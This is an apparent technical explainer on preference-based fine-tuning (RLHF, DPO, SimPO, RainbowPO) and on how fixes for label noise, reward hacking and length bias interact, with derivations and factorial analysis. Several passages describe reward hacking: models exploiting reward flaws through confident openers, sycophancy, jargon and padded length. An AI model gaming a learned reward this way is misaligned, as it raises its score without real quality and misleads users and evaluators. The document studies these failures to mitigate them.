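# Combining fixes for label noise, reward hacking and length bias in preference-based fine-tuning

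## Three failures of preference-based fine-tuning and the usual fixes

Preference-based fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate sample answers. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict these choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to drop the separate model. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that most openly released "aligned" models had until then only imitated sample answers, and that people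 needed some months after the paper's release in May 2023 to find data and settings with which the new method, DPO, worked.

Both methods fail in the same three ways: some preference labels are wrong, the model exploits flaws in the reward, or it learns to favor longer responses. Most of the usual fixes are small changes to one formula, so the formula comes first.

### From one comparison to a training loss

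For example, an annotator might compare two answers to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" One is 10 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and correctly says that ice is less dense than liquid water. The other is 40 tokens long and reads well, but wrongly says that ice floats because of air bubbles inside it. The annotator is in a hurry and marks the longer answer as better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair.

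To learn anything from the mark, one needs an assumption about where it came from. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%, so the model allows for some disagreement even when nobody makes a mistake. But Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no hidden reward can reproduce that.

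RLHF fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. It then trains the language model, called the policy and written $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The coefficient beta sets how strongly drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy tends to collapse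 onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log\big[\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big]$. Now divide $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ by its sum over all possible answers, $Z(x)$, so that it becomes a probability distribution $\pi^*$. The objective turns into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is

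$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller beta makes an answer's probability much more sensitive to its reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies the answer's relative probability by about 7 when beta is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible text. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward, which comes out as beta times the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus a second term, beta times the logarithm of $Z(x)$, and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference of two rewards appears there, both for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains involves the policy and the reference model alone. Write $u(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ and $\ell(z)$ for $-\log\sigma(z)$. Then

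$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \ell(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. The update is therefore stronger for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly than for pairs it has already learned.

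However, the push never quite reaches zero, because $\ell(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows on a pair that is always labeled the same way, whatever the value of beta. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO guarantees its KL limit only at the exact optimum and that nothing enforces the limit during training. RLHF, by contrast, penalizes the policy for drift at every step.

### What goes wrong

Label noise means that some labels don't match the preference behind them, as in the ice pair. *RE-PO*, a paper on robust training, traces the problem to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and low-effort or hostile feedback. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the simplest mathematical model, in which each label flips independently with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. If a share $p$ of clean labels favours an answer, a share $(1-\varepsilon)p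 + \varepsilon(1-p)$ of the noisy ones does. That share is closer to one half but on the same side of it, so random flips weaken a preference without reversing it.

Estimates of $\varepsilon$ vary considerably. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise of 20% to 40%, and a result in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook, suggests that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%, which must be converted to a flip rate. Two annotators who each err independently at rate $\varepsilon$ agree with probability $1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so 60% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 28%, and 75% agreement to about 15%. These rates are lower if part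 of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

Reward hacking occurs when a model increases its learned reward without improving true quality. Roitman gives the example of a model that earns reward for sounding confident and learns to begin with "Absolutely!" whether or not it is right. Reward hacking often involves ordinary features of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and found that preference models favoured these features and diverged from human judgement.

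If training continues long enough, the learned reward keeps climbing while true quality turns down. This stage is overoptimization. Measuring it takes a great many judgements of true quality, which is expensive with people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they then optimised policies against the small ones. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

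$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad\text{or}\quad R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The left-hand formula is for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and a reward model picks one. The right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. More comparisons improved the true score and reduced the damage.

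Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train a model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long-form answers to questions. The model's average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT but 53% on a set of technical questions, so the effect depends heavily on the data. They also trained a model with a reward based only on length, up to a target length. On WebGPT, it beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward.

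DPO shows the same length bias, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets. Chosen answers were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue dataset (79.6 tokens versus 75.7) and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries (37.9 versus 35.2). After plain DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long.

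A preference for longer answers is not always a bias, since a longer answer may contain more information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics, where a correct solution can be short or padded. If a reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one because of how densely they are written, that is clearly an error.

These failures overlap. Park and colleagues class verbosity as a case of reward exploitation, and it fits the definition because extra words raise the learned reward without improving quality. Length bias can also begin as label noise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence from several annotation efforts that annotators tend to pick the longer answer, and *BA-DPO* (2026) treats the bias as a property of the labels that then corrupts the model's outputs. The hurried annotator of the ice pair made this kind of mistake. Unlike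 random flips, these errors all favor the longer answer, so collecting more labels does not average them out.

### The usual fixes

The corrections for label noise change how the loss responds to the margin. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, trains as if each label were right only with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

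This loss has its minimum at a finite margin, $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Beyond that point the push on a pair reverses. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the smoothed loss is biased, meaning that its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and rescales:

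$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

We can check this loss by averaging it over a label that is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped otherwise. The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and those in $\ell(m)$ add up to $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)$, which equals $\ell(m)$.

Label smoothing and rDPO have similar formulas but opposite effects on DPO's updates. DPO weights its update on a pair by $\sigma(-m)$. Label smoothing lowers the weight to $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, while rDPO raises it to $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. The increase compensates for flipped labels, which push the wrong way and so reduce the average weight by exactly $\varepsilon$. However, the weight never falls to zero, so rDPO has no finite target on any single pair. Chowdhury and colleagues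 prove, for a simplified class of policies and given good coverage by the starting model, that the shortfall from the best policy grows by a factor of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is 2 at a flip rate of 25% and 5 at 40%. The proof assumes $\varepsilon$ is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

Filtering leaves the loss alone and removes doubtful pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[q_i \ge \tau]\;\ell(m_i)$$

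where $q_i$ estimates how likely label $i$ is to be right and $\tau$ is a threshold. The estimate might come from agreement among annotators, or from a reward model's own prediction for the pair. Filtering needs no flip rate, but it is only as good as $q_i$.

The simplest measure against reward hacking is a larger beta, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Roitman recommends starting DPO with a beta of 0.1, or 0.2 for noisy data and 0.5 where fine-tuning must not damage existing abilities. How much this helps is uncertain. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, true reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other settings.

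Reward-model ensembles go after the flaws themselves. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, differing only in random initialisation and the order of the examples, and combined their scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

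Averaging the ensemble's scores gives limited protection, because one member that badly overrates an answer still raises the mean. Taking the lowest score blocks any exploit that fails on at least one member, though it can be too conservative. The variance version penalizes disagreement between members, with a weight $\lambda$ that the practitioner has to choose.

For length, RLHF can subtract a penalty from the reward, giving $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ the price of each. Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty of this sort on three datasets, and on two of them training failed to raise the reward at all. Park and colleagues carried the penalty through the DPO derivation and obtained R-DPO:

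$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = \ell\big(m + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

The plus sign in front of the chosen answer's length is correct, although it may seem to reward length. When the chosen answer is longer, the added term makes the loss treat the pair as partly learned already, so training pushes less strongly towards that answer, and it pushes more strongly when the chosen answer is shorter. Neither form of penalty is certain to fix length bias. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied both to repeated rounds of DPO and found only a limited reduction in length.

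Length normalisation divides an answer's log-probability score by its number of tokens. The best-known version, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also removes the reference model and requires the chosen answer to win by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = \ell\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They reported length-controlled win rates, the share of comparisons won after a statistical adjustment for answer length. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DPO reached 15.1%, R-DPO 17.4% and SimPO 21.5%. SimPO's higher score cannot be attributed to length normalisation alone, because SimPO differs from DPO in three respects, as *RainbowPO* (2024) sets out.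 However, removing the normalisation from SimPO led to longer and worse answers.

### One pair by hand

Suppose training has been running for a while and the ice pair comes up. The table gives the log-probability of each answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, excluding prompt tokens.

| | Chosen (40 tokens) | Rejected (10 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60.0 | −15.0 |
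| Policy | −56.0 | −13.0 |
| Log-ratio $u$ | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| Log-ratio per token | +0.10 | +0.20 |

With beta at 0.1, the DPO margin is $0.1 \times (4.0 - 2.0) = 0.2$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2) = 0.60$ and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$. By this measure, the policy has begun to learn the pair.

The policy has raised the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.20 in the short answer and 0.10 in the long one. The long answer has the larger total log-ratio because it has four times as many tokens. If we divide each log-ratio by length, and set beta to 2 because averages are much smaller than sums, the margin is $2 \times (0.10 - 0.20) = -0.2$, so the same policy now counts as ranking the pair incorrectly.

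| Loss | Settings | Margin | Weight of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| DPO, larger beta | β = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Label smoothing | β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Robust DPO | β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| R-DPO | β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| DPO with length normalisation | β = 2 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Length normalisation raises the weight on the pair but divides the push on each token by the length of the answer. Under DPO, each token of the long answer gets an upward push of $0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.045$. Under the normalised loss, it gets $2 \times 0.55 / 40$, or about 0.028, while each token of the short answer gets a downward push of 0.11. The label is wrong, because the short answer is the correct one, but no loss in the table can detect this. Robust DPO corrects for label noise only on average over many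 pairs, and it gives this mistaken label more weight than plain DPO does.

Sources disagree about whether DPO favours longer or shorter answers. At the start of training it favours neither, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which makes both log-ratios exactly zero whatever the lengths. Roitman argues that summing over tokens implicitly penalises verbosity, since every additional token lowers the total. That is true of the raw log-probabilities, which are −56 for the long answer and −13 for the short one, and a loss built on those alone would start the long answer far behind. But the doubling in length that Park and colleagues measured under DPO is hard to reconcile with a built-in penalty on long answers.

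### Why one fix can change what another does

The interaction between two fixes is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. There is reason to expect interactions here because the fixes act on overlapping parts of the training process, and the formulas show which parts they share.

Most of these fixes act on the margin. Beta multiplies it, R-DPO adds a length term to it, length normalisation divides each response's part of it by that response's length, and noise corrections change how the loss depends on its size. A noise correction uses only the total margin for each pair, so it can't distinguish the policy's contribution from that of a length term. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing stops increasing the margin once it reaches 2.2, and on the ice pair R-DPO's length term supplies 0.3 of that.

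They also share the data. Filtering out doubtful pairs changes how often the longer answer is the chosen one in the pairs that remain, unless doubt is unrelated to length. Ensemble members trained on the same labels can all learn the same bias toward long answers, and then even the lowest of five scores reflects it. DPO trains without a reward model, but it can still inherit such biases because a reward model is often used earlier to build the preference pairs. For part of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and used a ranking model to pick the best and worst as the pair, so the labels reflected that model's preferences.

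Finally, all three fixes affect how the policy drifts from the reference model. Gao and colleagues describe KL divergence, which measures this drift, as "a resource to be spent", and a policy can use it on better content or on more words. A length correction changes what the policy uses it for, and beta changes how much is available. Label smoothing also affects the amount, although it is meant to handle label noise. Its target margin of 2.2 corresponds to a gap of 22 between the two log-ratios when beta is 0.1, and to a gap of 4.4 when beta is 0.5. Adding label smoothing and then raising beta to reduce reward hacking therefore tightens the same limit twice.

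## Testing whether two fixes add up, cancel or conflict

Measuring the interaction between two fixes takes at least four trained models: one with neither fix, one with each fix alone, and one with both. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. Let $Y_{00}$ be the score with neither fix, $Y_{10}$ the score with only fix A, $Y_{01}$ the score with only fix B, and $Y_{11}$ the score with both. The interaction is

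$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = \underbrace{(Y_{11} - Y_{01})}_{\text{effect of A with B}} - \underbrace{(Y_{10} - Y_{00})}_{\text{effect of A without B}}$$

Practitioners usually care about the right-hand form. If a fix gained 3 points over plain DPO in one paper, they want to know whether it will still gain 3 points in a recipe that already contains another fix.

Suppose plain DPO wins 40% of its comparisons, and either label smoothing or a length penalty raises that to 43%. The model with both fixes could then land in several places:

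| Win rate with both | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | +2 | The fixes reinforce each other |
| 46% | 0 | They add up |
| 44% | −2 | They overlap, but both together still beat either alone |
| 42% | −4 | They conflict, and adding the second fix does harm |

So a negative interaction is not in itself a reason to drop a fix.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If each fix alone raises a win rate from 80% to 90%, adding the gains in percentage points gives 100% for both together. Each fix also multiplies the odds of winning by 2.25 (from 4 to 9), and applying that factor twice gives a win rate of 95.3%. If a model with both fixes wins 95.3% of the time, the interaction is −4.7 points on the percentage scale and zero on the odds scale. The two scales almost agree near 50%.

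The interaction can't be calculated if one of the four models is missing. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, on models with 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, Li used only LoRA because full fine-tuning did not fit on the available hardware. SimPO scored 6.90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either method at 3 billion parameters, and 85.82% with LoRA at 7 billion. Li attributes the jump to scale rather than to LoRA. That seems likely, but without the missing model we can't rule out that LoRA contributed at 7 billion parameters, even though it made no difference at 3 billion.

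### Harm outside the target

A fix can solve its target problem but make something else worse, and a single overall score may hide this. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes adding a length term to DPO. Answers became shorter, as intended, but plain DPO performed better, particularly on mathematics and coding. The Ling developers suspect that the length term weakened training on hard problems that need long solutions.

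*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar trade-off in reward models. Researchers tried two methods, balancing answer lengths in the data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between reward and length but made the reward model less accurate at picking the preferred answer. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

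General abilities can decline too. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several losses on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. DPO lowered the average by 2.80 points and SimPO by 3.27. The gap was larger on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, where SimPO lost 7.47 points and DPO 1.45. Length normalisation need not be the cause, since N-DPO, another length-normalised loss, lost only 0.98 points on average.

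The table below shows how each fix affects each failure. A conflict appears as "worse" in the column for a failure that the fix doesn't target. Entries with "may" are expectations based on the formulas or practitioners' advice, and a dash means that neither these experiments nor the formulas establish the effect.

| Fix | Label noise | Reward hacking | Length bias | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
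| Label smoothing | Target | May help, since it caps the margin | Little help if errors favour length | – |
| Larger beta | May help | Target | May help, since it limits drift | May help |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | No help with errors all members share | Target | No help with a bias all members share | – |
| Length term in DPO | – | – | Target; answers got shorter | Worse on mathematics and coding |
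| Length balancing, or a separate length output | – | Worse: less accurate reward | Target; weaker link to length | – |
| SimPO | – | – | Target | Worse than DPO on HellaSwag, better on some other tests |

Anyone testing a new pair of fixes can fill in such a table from the four models if they measure every failure on every model. A model can still do well in every column and have a flaw that no column covers.

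### What the common ablations miss

Most papers report ablations, which are experiments that add or remove one component at a time, instead of running the full factorial design. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes two patterns. One removes each component in turn from the full system (leave-one-out), and the other adds components one after another to the baseline. A third pattern, common in work on DPO, adds each component to the baseline separately. For $k$ components, each pattern needs $k+1$ models, while the full factorial needs $2^k$.

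Testing each fix separately cannot reveal two fixes that work only in combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a factorial design to test four components of a coding agent. A practitioner who discards every fix that fails on its own may lose one that would have helped when combined with another.

Adding fixes in sequence tests some combinations, but the credit each fix gets depends on the order. In the 44% example above, whichever fix is added first appears to be worth 3 points and the other 1.

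Leave-one-out testing can make fixes that do the same job look useless. If two fixes each raise the win rate from 40% to 43% and the model with both also wins 43%, removing either one leaves the win rate unchanged, but removing both lowers it to 40%. According to the engineering guide, a clean ablation measures a component's contribution on one benchmark but doesn't show that components are independent.

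With exactly three fixes, a team that has tested adding each fix separately and leaving each one out, under the same settings, already has the full factorial. Adding each fix separately requires the baseline and three models with one fix each. Leave-one-out requires three models with two fixes each and one with all three. Together these make up all eight combinations.

### RainbowPO as a worked example

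*RainbowPO* comes close to covering those eight combinations. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs built using Meng and colleagues' method, in which a reward model ranks the model's own answers. They then scored the trained models on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the main judge and Llama-3-70B as the second.

The team sorted the many variants of DPO into components. Length normalisation addresses length bias. The other components fit the three failures only roughly:

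- **Reference-policy mixing** changes the point from which the loss measures drift, so it bears on reward hacking. It blends the reference model with an imaginary policy that prefers every chosen answer by a fixed amount.
- **Contextual scaling** shrinks the margin on pairs where the reference model's predictions are uncertain. This is somewhat like a noise correction, although it never estimates whether a label is wrong.
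- **Rejection sampling** selects training answers with the help of the reward model, so that they resemble what the best policy would write. That should keep the data relevant as the policy changes, but it also gives the reward model's flaws more influence.
- **A squared loss** gives the margin a finite target, as label smoothing does.

The team also tried SimPO's fixed margin and an extra supervised loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. They did not test methods for noisy labels, but they list rDPO among their ideas for future work. A reward model produced the labels, so any noise came from that model's errors rather than an annotator's.

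Plain DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.88% with GPT-4 as judge, and length normalisation raised this to 44.27%. The next table shows how many points each further component added or removed when applied to plain DPO and to length-normalised DPO. The difference between a component's two effects is its interaction with length normalisation.

| Component | Alone on DPO (GPT-4) | On top of length normalisation (GPT-4) | Interaction (GPT-4) | Interaction (Llama-3-70B) |
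|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-policy mixing | −1.70 | +3.18 | +4.88 | −2.35 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +1.65 | +2.39 | −1.77 |
| Fixed margin | −0.18 | −1.50 | −1.32 | −1.61 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | −1.05 | −2.04 | −1.42 |
| Squared loss | −2.35 | not run | – | – |
| Supervised loss | not run | −4.37 | – | – |

With GPT-4 as judge, mixing would have failed a test on plain DPO, but it became one of the three components of the final method. Rejection sampling showed the opposite pattern, with a small gain on plain DPO and a small loss in combination. The squared loss did badly alone, and the team dropped it without testing it with length normalisation, so we don't know whether it would have improved as mixing did.

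For the supervised loss, the missing run is the one on plain DPO. Adding the loss on top of length normalisation lowered the score by 4.37 points, but without that run, the drop could come from an interaction between the two or from a loss that also hurts on its own. Length-normalised DPO may still benefit from protecting the probability of its answers. N-DPO adds a term for maintaining probability mass, and in the ablation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, AlpacaEval results were better with the term than without it.

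There is a plausible reason for the mixing result. At the team's setting, mixing keeps only a quarter of the reference model's log-probability in the loss. Three quarters of each answer's raw log-probability therefore remains uncancelled at the start of training, and a raw log-probability depends on length. Take the ice pair again, where the reference model gives −60 to the 40-token chosen answer and −15 to the 10-token rejected one. With the team's beta of 0.01 for DPO, and leaving aside a constant, the initial margin is

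$$0.75 \times 0.01 \times (-60 + 15) = -0.34$$

The loss treats the pair as one that the policy gets wrong and pushes harder towards the longer answer. Under length normalisation both answers score −1.5 per token, so the difference disappears. This fits the GPT-4 scores but not the scores from Llama-3-70B, on which mixing gained 2.89 points alone and only 0.54 on top of length normalisation.

#### Three values for one component

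The final method combines length normalisation, mixing and contextual scaling. Added in sequence, they took the win rate from 41.88% to 44.27%, then 47.45%, then 48.52% after a change to the learning-rate warm-up (the opening phase in which training steps gradually grow), and finally 51.66%. The full method's leave-one-out results complete the comparison:

| Component | Added alone | Added in sequence | Lost when removed |
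|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.39 | +2.39 | 5.98 |
| Reference-policy mixing | −1.70 | +3.18 | 1.14 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +3.14 | 3.14 |

The separate effects add up to −0.05 points, but the actual gain was 9.78 points. Some of that gain came from the new warm-up, which raised plain DPO by 1.77 points to 43.65%. Tests on plain DPO would not have predicted the remaining gain of about 8 points.

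The team concludes that every component is necessary. The evidence is strong for length normalisation, since removing it lowered the score by about 6 points with either GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as judge. It is much weaker for mixing, since removing that lowered the score by 1.14 points with GPT-4 but raised it by 0.70 with Llama-3-70B.

We can also check whether mixing and length normalisation still reinforce each other once contextual scaling is present. The four win rates needed are 51.66% for the full method, 50.52% without mixing, 45.68% without length normalisation, and 41.14% for contextual scaling alone:

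$$51.66 - 50.52 - 45.68 + 41.14 = -3.40$$

The interaction has changed sign, from +4.88 to −3.40. However, the run with contextual scaling alone used the old warm-up. If the new warm-up had raised that run's score by 1.77 points, as it did for plain DPO, the interaction would be −1.63. Either contextual scaling changes how the other two components combine, or the numbers are less precise than they look.

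### How far to trust an interaction

*RainbowPO* reports standard errors of about 0.75 points for the length-controlled win rates. An interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.75^2} = 1.5$ points. The mixing interaction of +4.88 is 3.3 standard errors from zero. The interactions for contextual scaling, rejection sampling and the fixed margin are 1.6, 1.4 and 0.9 standard errors from zero, so chance could explain all three. A leave-one-out loss has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could also explain the 1.14-point loss from removing mixing.

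Assuming independence probably overstates the standard error, because all the models answered the same 805 questions. If some questions are hard for every model, part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of models' scores, the standard error of an interaction falls to about 1.1 points.

Other sources of error have the opposite effect, and the published error bars omit them. The largest is probably variation between training runs, because repeating the same recipe with a new random seed changes the order of the examples and gives a somewhat different model. AlpacaEval's error bars measure only the uncertainty of evaluating one trained model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) likewise takes its standard errors from the benchmark's official software.

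Li's results give some idea of how much scores vary between seeds. Three runs of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22% on GSM8K, a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Three runs of SimPO scored 36.85%, 38.06% and 41.09%, a standard deviation of 2.2 points. (Li reports slightly smaller standard deviations because he divides by the number of runs rather than by one less.) These values may not apply to win rates, since they measure accuracy in mathematics. If they did, the standard error of an interaction would rise from 1.5 points to 2.1 with DPO's spread and to 4.6 with SimPO's, which is large enough that chance could plausibly explain even the mixing result.

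The spread is not always so large. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports only marginal differences between seeds in both scores and answer lengths. Checking that the seeds have any effect is easy, though. In Li's first runs, a software fault fixed the order of the data, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times. After the repair, the average was 49.08%.

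The judge also introduces error. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that when a GPT model scored the same answers repeatedly, results varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench, which also uses a model as judge. Changing the judge can have a larger effect. Estimates of the mixing interaction for the same trained models differed by 7.2 points between GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as judges, so random variation in training cannot explain the gap.

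The other four Llama-3-70B interactions also need careful interpretation. All four are negative, but they aren't independent evidence of a pattern, because they share the scores for plain DPO and length normalisation alone. If the score for length normalisation alone were too high, it would make all four negative.

#### Settings that change between models

The models in *RainbowPO* also differ in their settings. Plain DPO used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, while length-normalised DPO used a beta of 10 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Length normalisation calls for a larger beta, but the learning rate more than tripled as well. Length normalisation with contextual scaling scored 45.92% in one comparison and 50.52% in another, apparently only because the warm-up differed.

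The team tuned the settings for mixing with length normalisation on, then used the same settings without it, which may have understated how well mixing works alone.

Tests of combined fixes should allow some tuning. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. Adding length normalisation to it significantly hurt results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts. Because the normalisation also effectively lowers beta, as the paper notes, adding it without adjusting beta changes two things at once.

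Using the same settings for every model shows what happens when a practitioner adds a second fix to an existing recipe. Tuning every model equally shows whether the best recipe with both fixes beats the best recipe with one. Both comparisons are useful, but tuning only some of the models provides neither.

Tuning also inflates scores if it uses the test questions. *RainbowPO*, for instance, chose the temperature for rejection sampling by comparing five values on AlpacaEval 2 itself. If five settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 0.75 points, the best of the five will look about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of prompts and report results on another.

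### Testing all three kinds of fix together

Six literature searches in late 2026 found no experiment that tests a noise correction, a measure against reward hacking and a length correction in all eight combinations. The nearest large studies compare methods one at a time. Li tested 20 variants of DPO, including label smoothing and SimPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None significantly beat plain DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse, although SimPO came out ahead at 7 billion parameters. The down-sampled KL study included baselines for noise removal and for limiting verbosity, but it compared them as competing methods and did not combine them.

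Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran more than 3,500 training runs across 17 algorithms. They used a factorial grid of three learning rates, three weights on the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to each algorithm. Based on the best settings, they suggest that a small learning rate and a strong KL penalty may together constrain a model too much. DPO does not fit this idea well, since its best run on two of their three tasks combined the smallest learning rate with the strongest penalty. The grid does not include any correction for label noise or length bias.

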